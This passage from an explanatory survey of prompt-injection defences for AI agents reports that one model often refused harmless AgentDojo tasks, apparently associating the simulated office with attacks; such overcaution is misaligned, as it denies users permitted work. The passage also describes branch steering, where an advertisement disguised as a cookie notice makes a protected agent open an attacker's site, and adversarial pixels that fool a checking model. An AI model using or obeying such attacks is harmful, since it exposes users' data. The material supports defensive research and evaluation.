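*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this problem. A planning model without access to the screen writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The program then follows the matching branch. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared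 with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. It is based on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the protection. The protected agent solved 31 of them, or 28%, on the first attempt. Claude's unprotected score was only 37.7% because the experiment capped it at 15 steps. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

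The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models seems to be based on comparing three attempts with one. On a single attempt, UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 51 of the 339 tasks that software could score when it was protected, and apparently 60 when it was not.

Compared with the unprotected agent, the protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens, and a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version used so many because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

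An attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice. The program includes a routine for closing cookie notices, so when the vision model returns the advertisement's position, the program clicks on it and opens the attacker's website.

Two extra defences each missed some attacks. One compared the vision model's answer with the web page's underlying code. It caught the fake notice in simple banner advertisements but missed it in a more flexible type of advertisement, where the attacker could disguise the code too. The other used a second vision model to check the answer, but that model struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without blocking legitimate work. Carefully altered pixels in an advertisement got past it even on a strict setting that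 caused many false alarms. The attacker knew the task and the tools and could roughly predict the plan, so these tests come closer to adaptive testing than AgentDojo's standard attacks do.

### If the model already resists the attack

The separation would be hard to justify if good models ignored planted instructions anyway, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs without CaMeL provide some evidence that they do. The last column of the table applies each model's attack rate to 100,000 runs that each contain an attack.

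| Model | Attacks that succeeded in 949 tests | Successes expected in 100,000 attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 36,100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 24,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 2,100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0 (up to about 400 at the 95% limit) |

Flash Lite's low rate of obeying injections probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to attack, since it completed only 28% of harmless tasks. But GPT-5.5 completed 87% of them and obeyed no injections. On this benchmark, a company using GPT-5.5 would gain no measurable security from CaMeL and would get fewer tasks done.

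No attack succeeded in 949 tests of GPT-5.5 on its own or in 949 tests of GPT-5.5 with Multi-CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show which is better protected. In both cases, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs up to 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model. They cite a large public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. Odersky and colleagues also cite evidence that adaptive attacks get past existing defences. A model may also recognise a well-known test. Fable 5 often refused AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the simulated office with attacks.

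In practice, most runs contain no attack. If one run in 1,000 did, Fable 5's rate would mean one or two successes in 100,000 runs, and GPT-5.5's upper limit would mean less than one. An attacker who can keep trying changes the calculation. Suppose a model obeys only one injection in 100,000, a rate far too small for 949 tests to detect. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100,000 succeeds is

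1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

One success against the purchasing agent could expose all twelve contracts, unless something besides the model limits where they can go.

The objection is persuasive for an agent that can do little harm, and a company might reasonably rely on a resistant model and narrow credentials alone for such an agent. It is much less persuasive for an agent that reads rivals' prices and writes to suppliers, because resistance is measured against past attacks and a supplier can choose a new one. Using better models also seems to reduce the work lost to the architecture, since the strongest models lost the least under CaMeL on AssetOpsBench.

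### Proofs and products

Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has tried. LLMbda's theorem applies to every program in its language, and if a plan relabels nothing, even a fully compromised planning model can't bypass the checks on the tools. But the developer must label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool, and the language doesn't prevent the planning model from relabelling data freely. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee depends on an argument about the protocol. That argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current software may not.

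Some commercial products already use simpler parts of the separation. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy enforces written access rules while an agent runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs the agent's code in a sandbox, according to company documentation cited by Odersky and colleagues. They argue that rules like Amazon's offer little more than access lists, because such rules can't require code to process a contract without side effects. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning restricts who may use a model trained on company files.

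The more complete designs are at an earlier stage. Microsoft and Google have published code for FIDES and CaMeL, which Foerster and colleagues used for their experiments. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT a proof of concept, and the LLMbda agent has worked only in a simulated bank. EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws showed that outside text could make a widely used product leak data, but there is no comparable record for an agent with separate planning and quarantined models. The benchmarks also don't measure how employees would react to an agent that refuses part of their work, or how many would ask to have its checks switched off.
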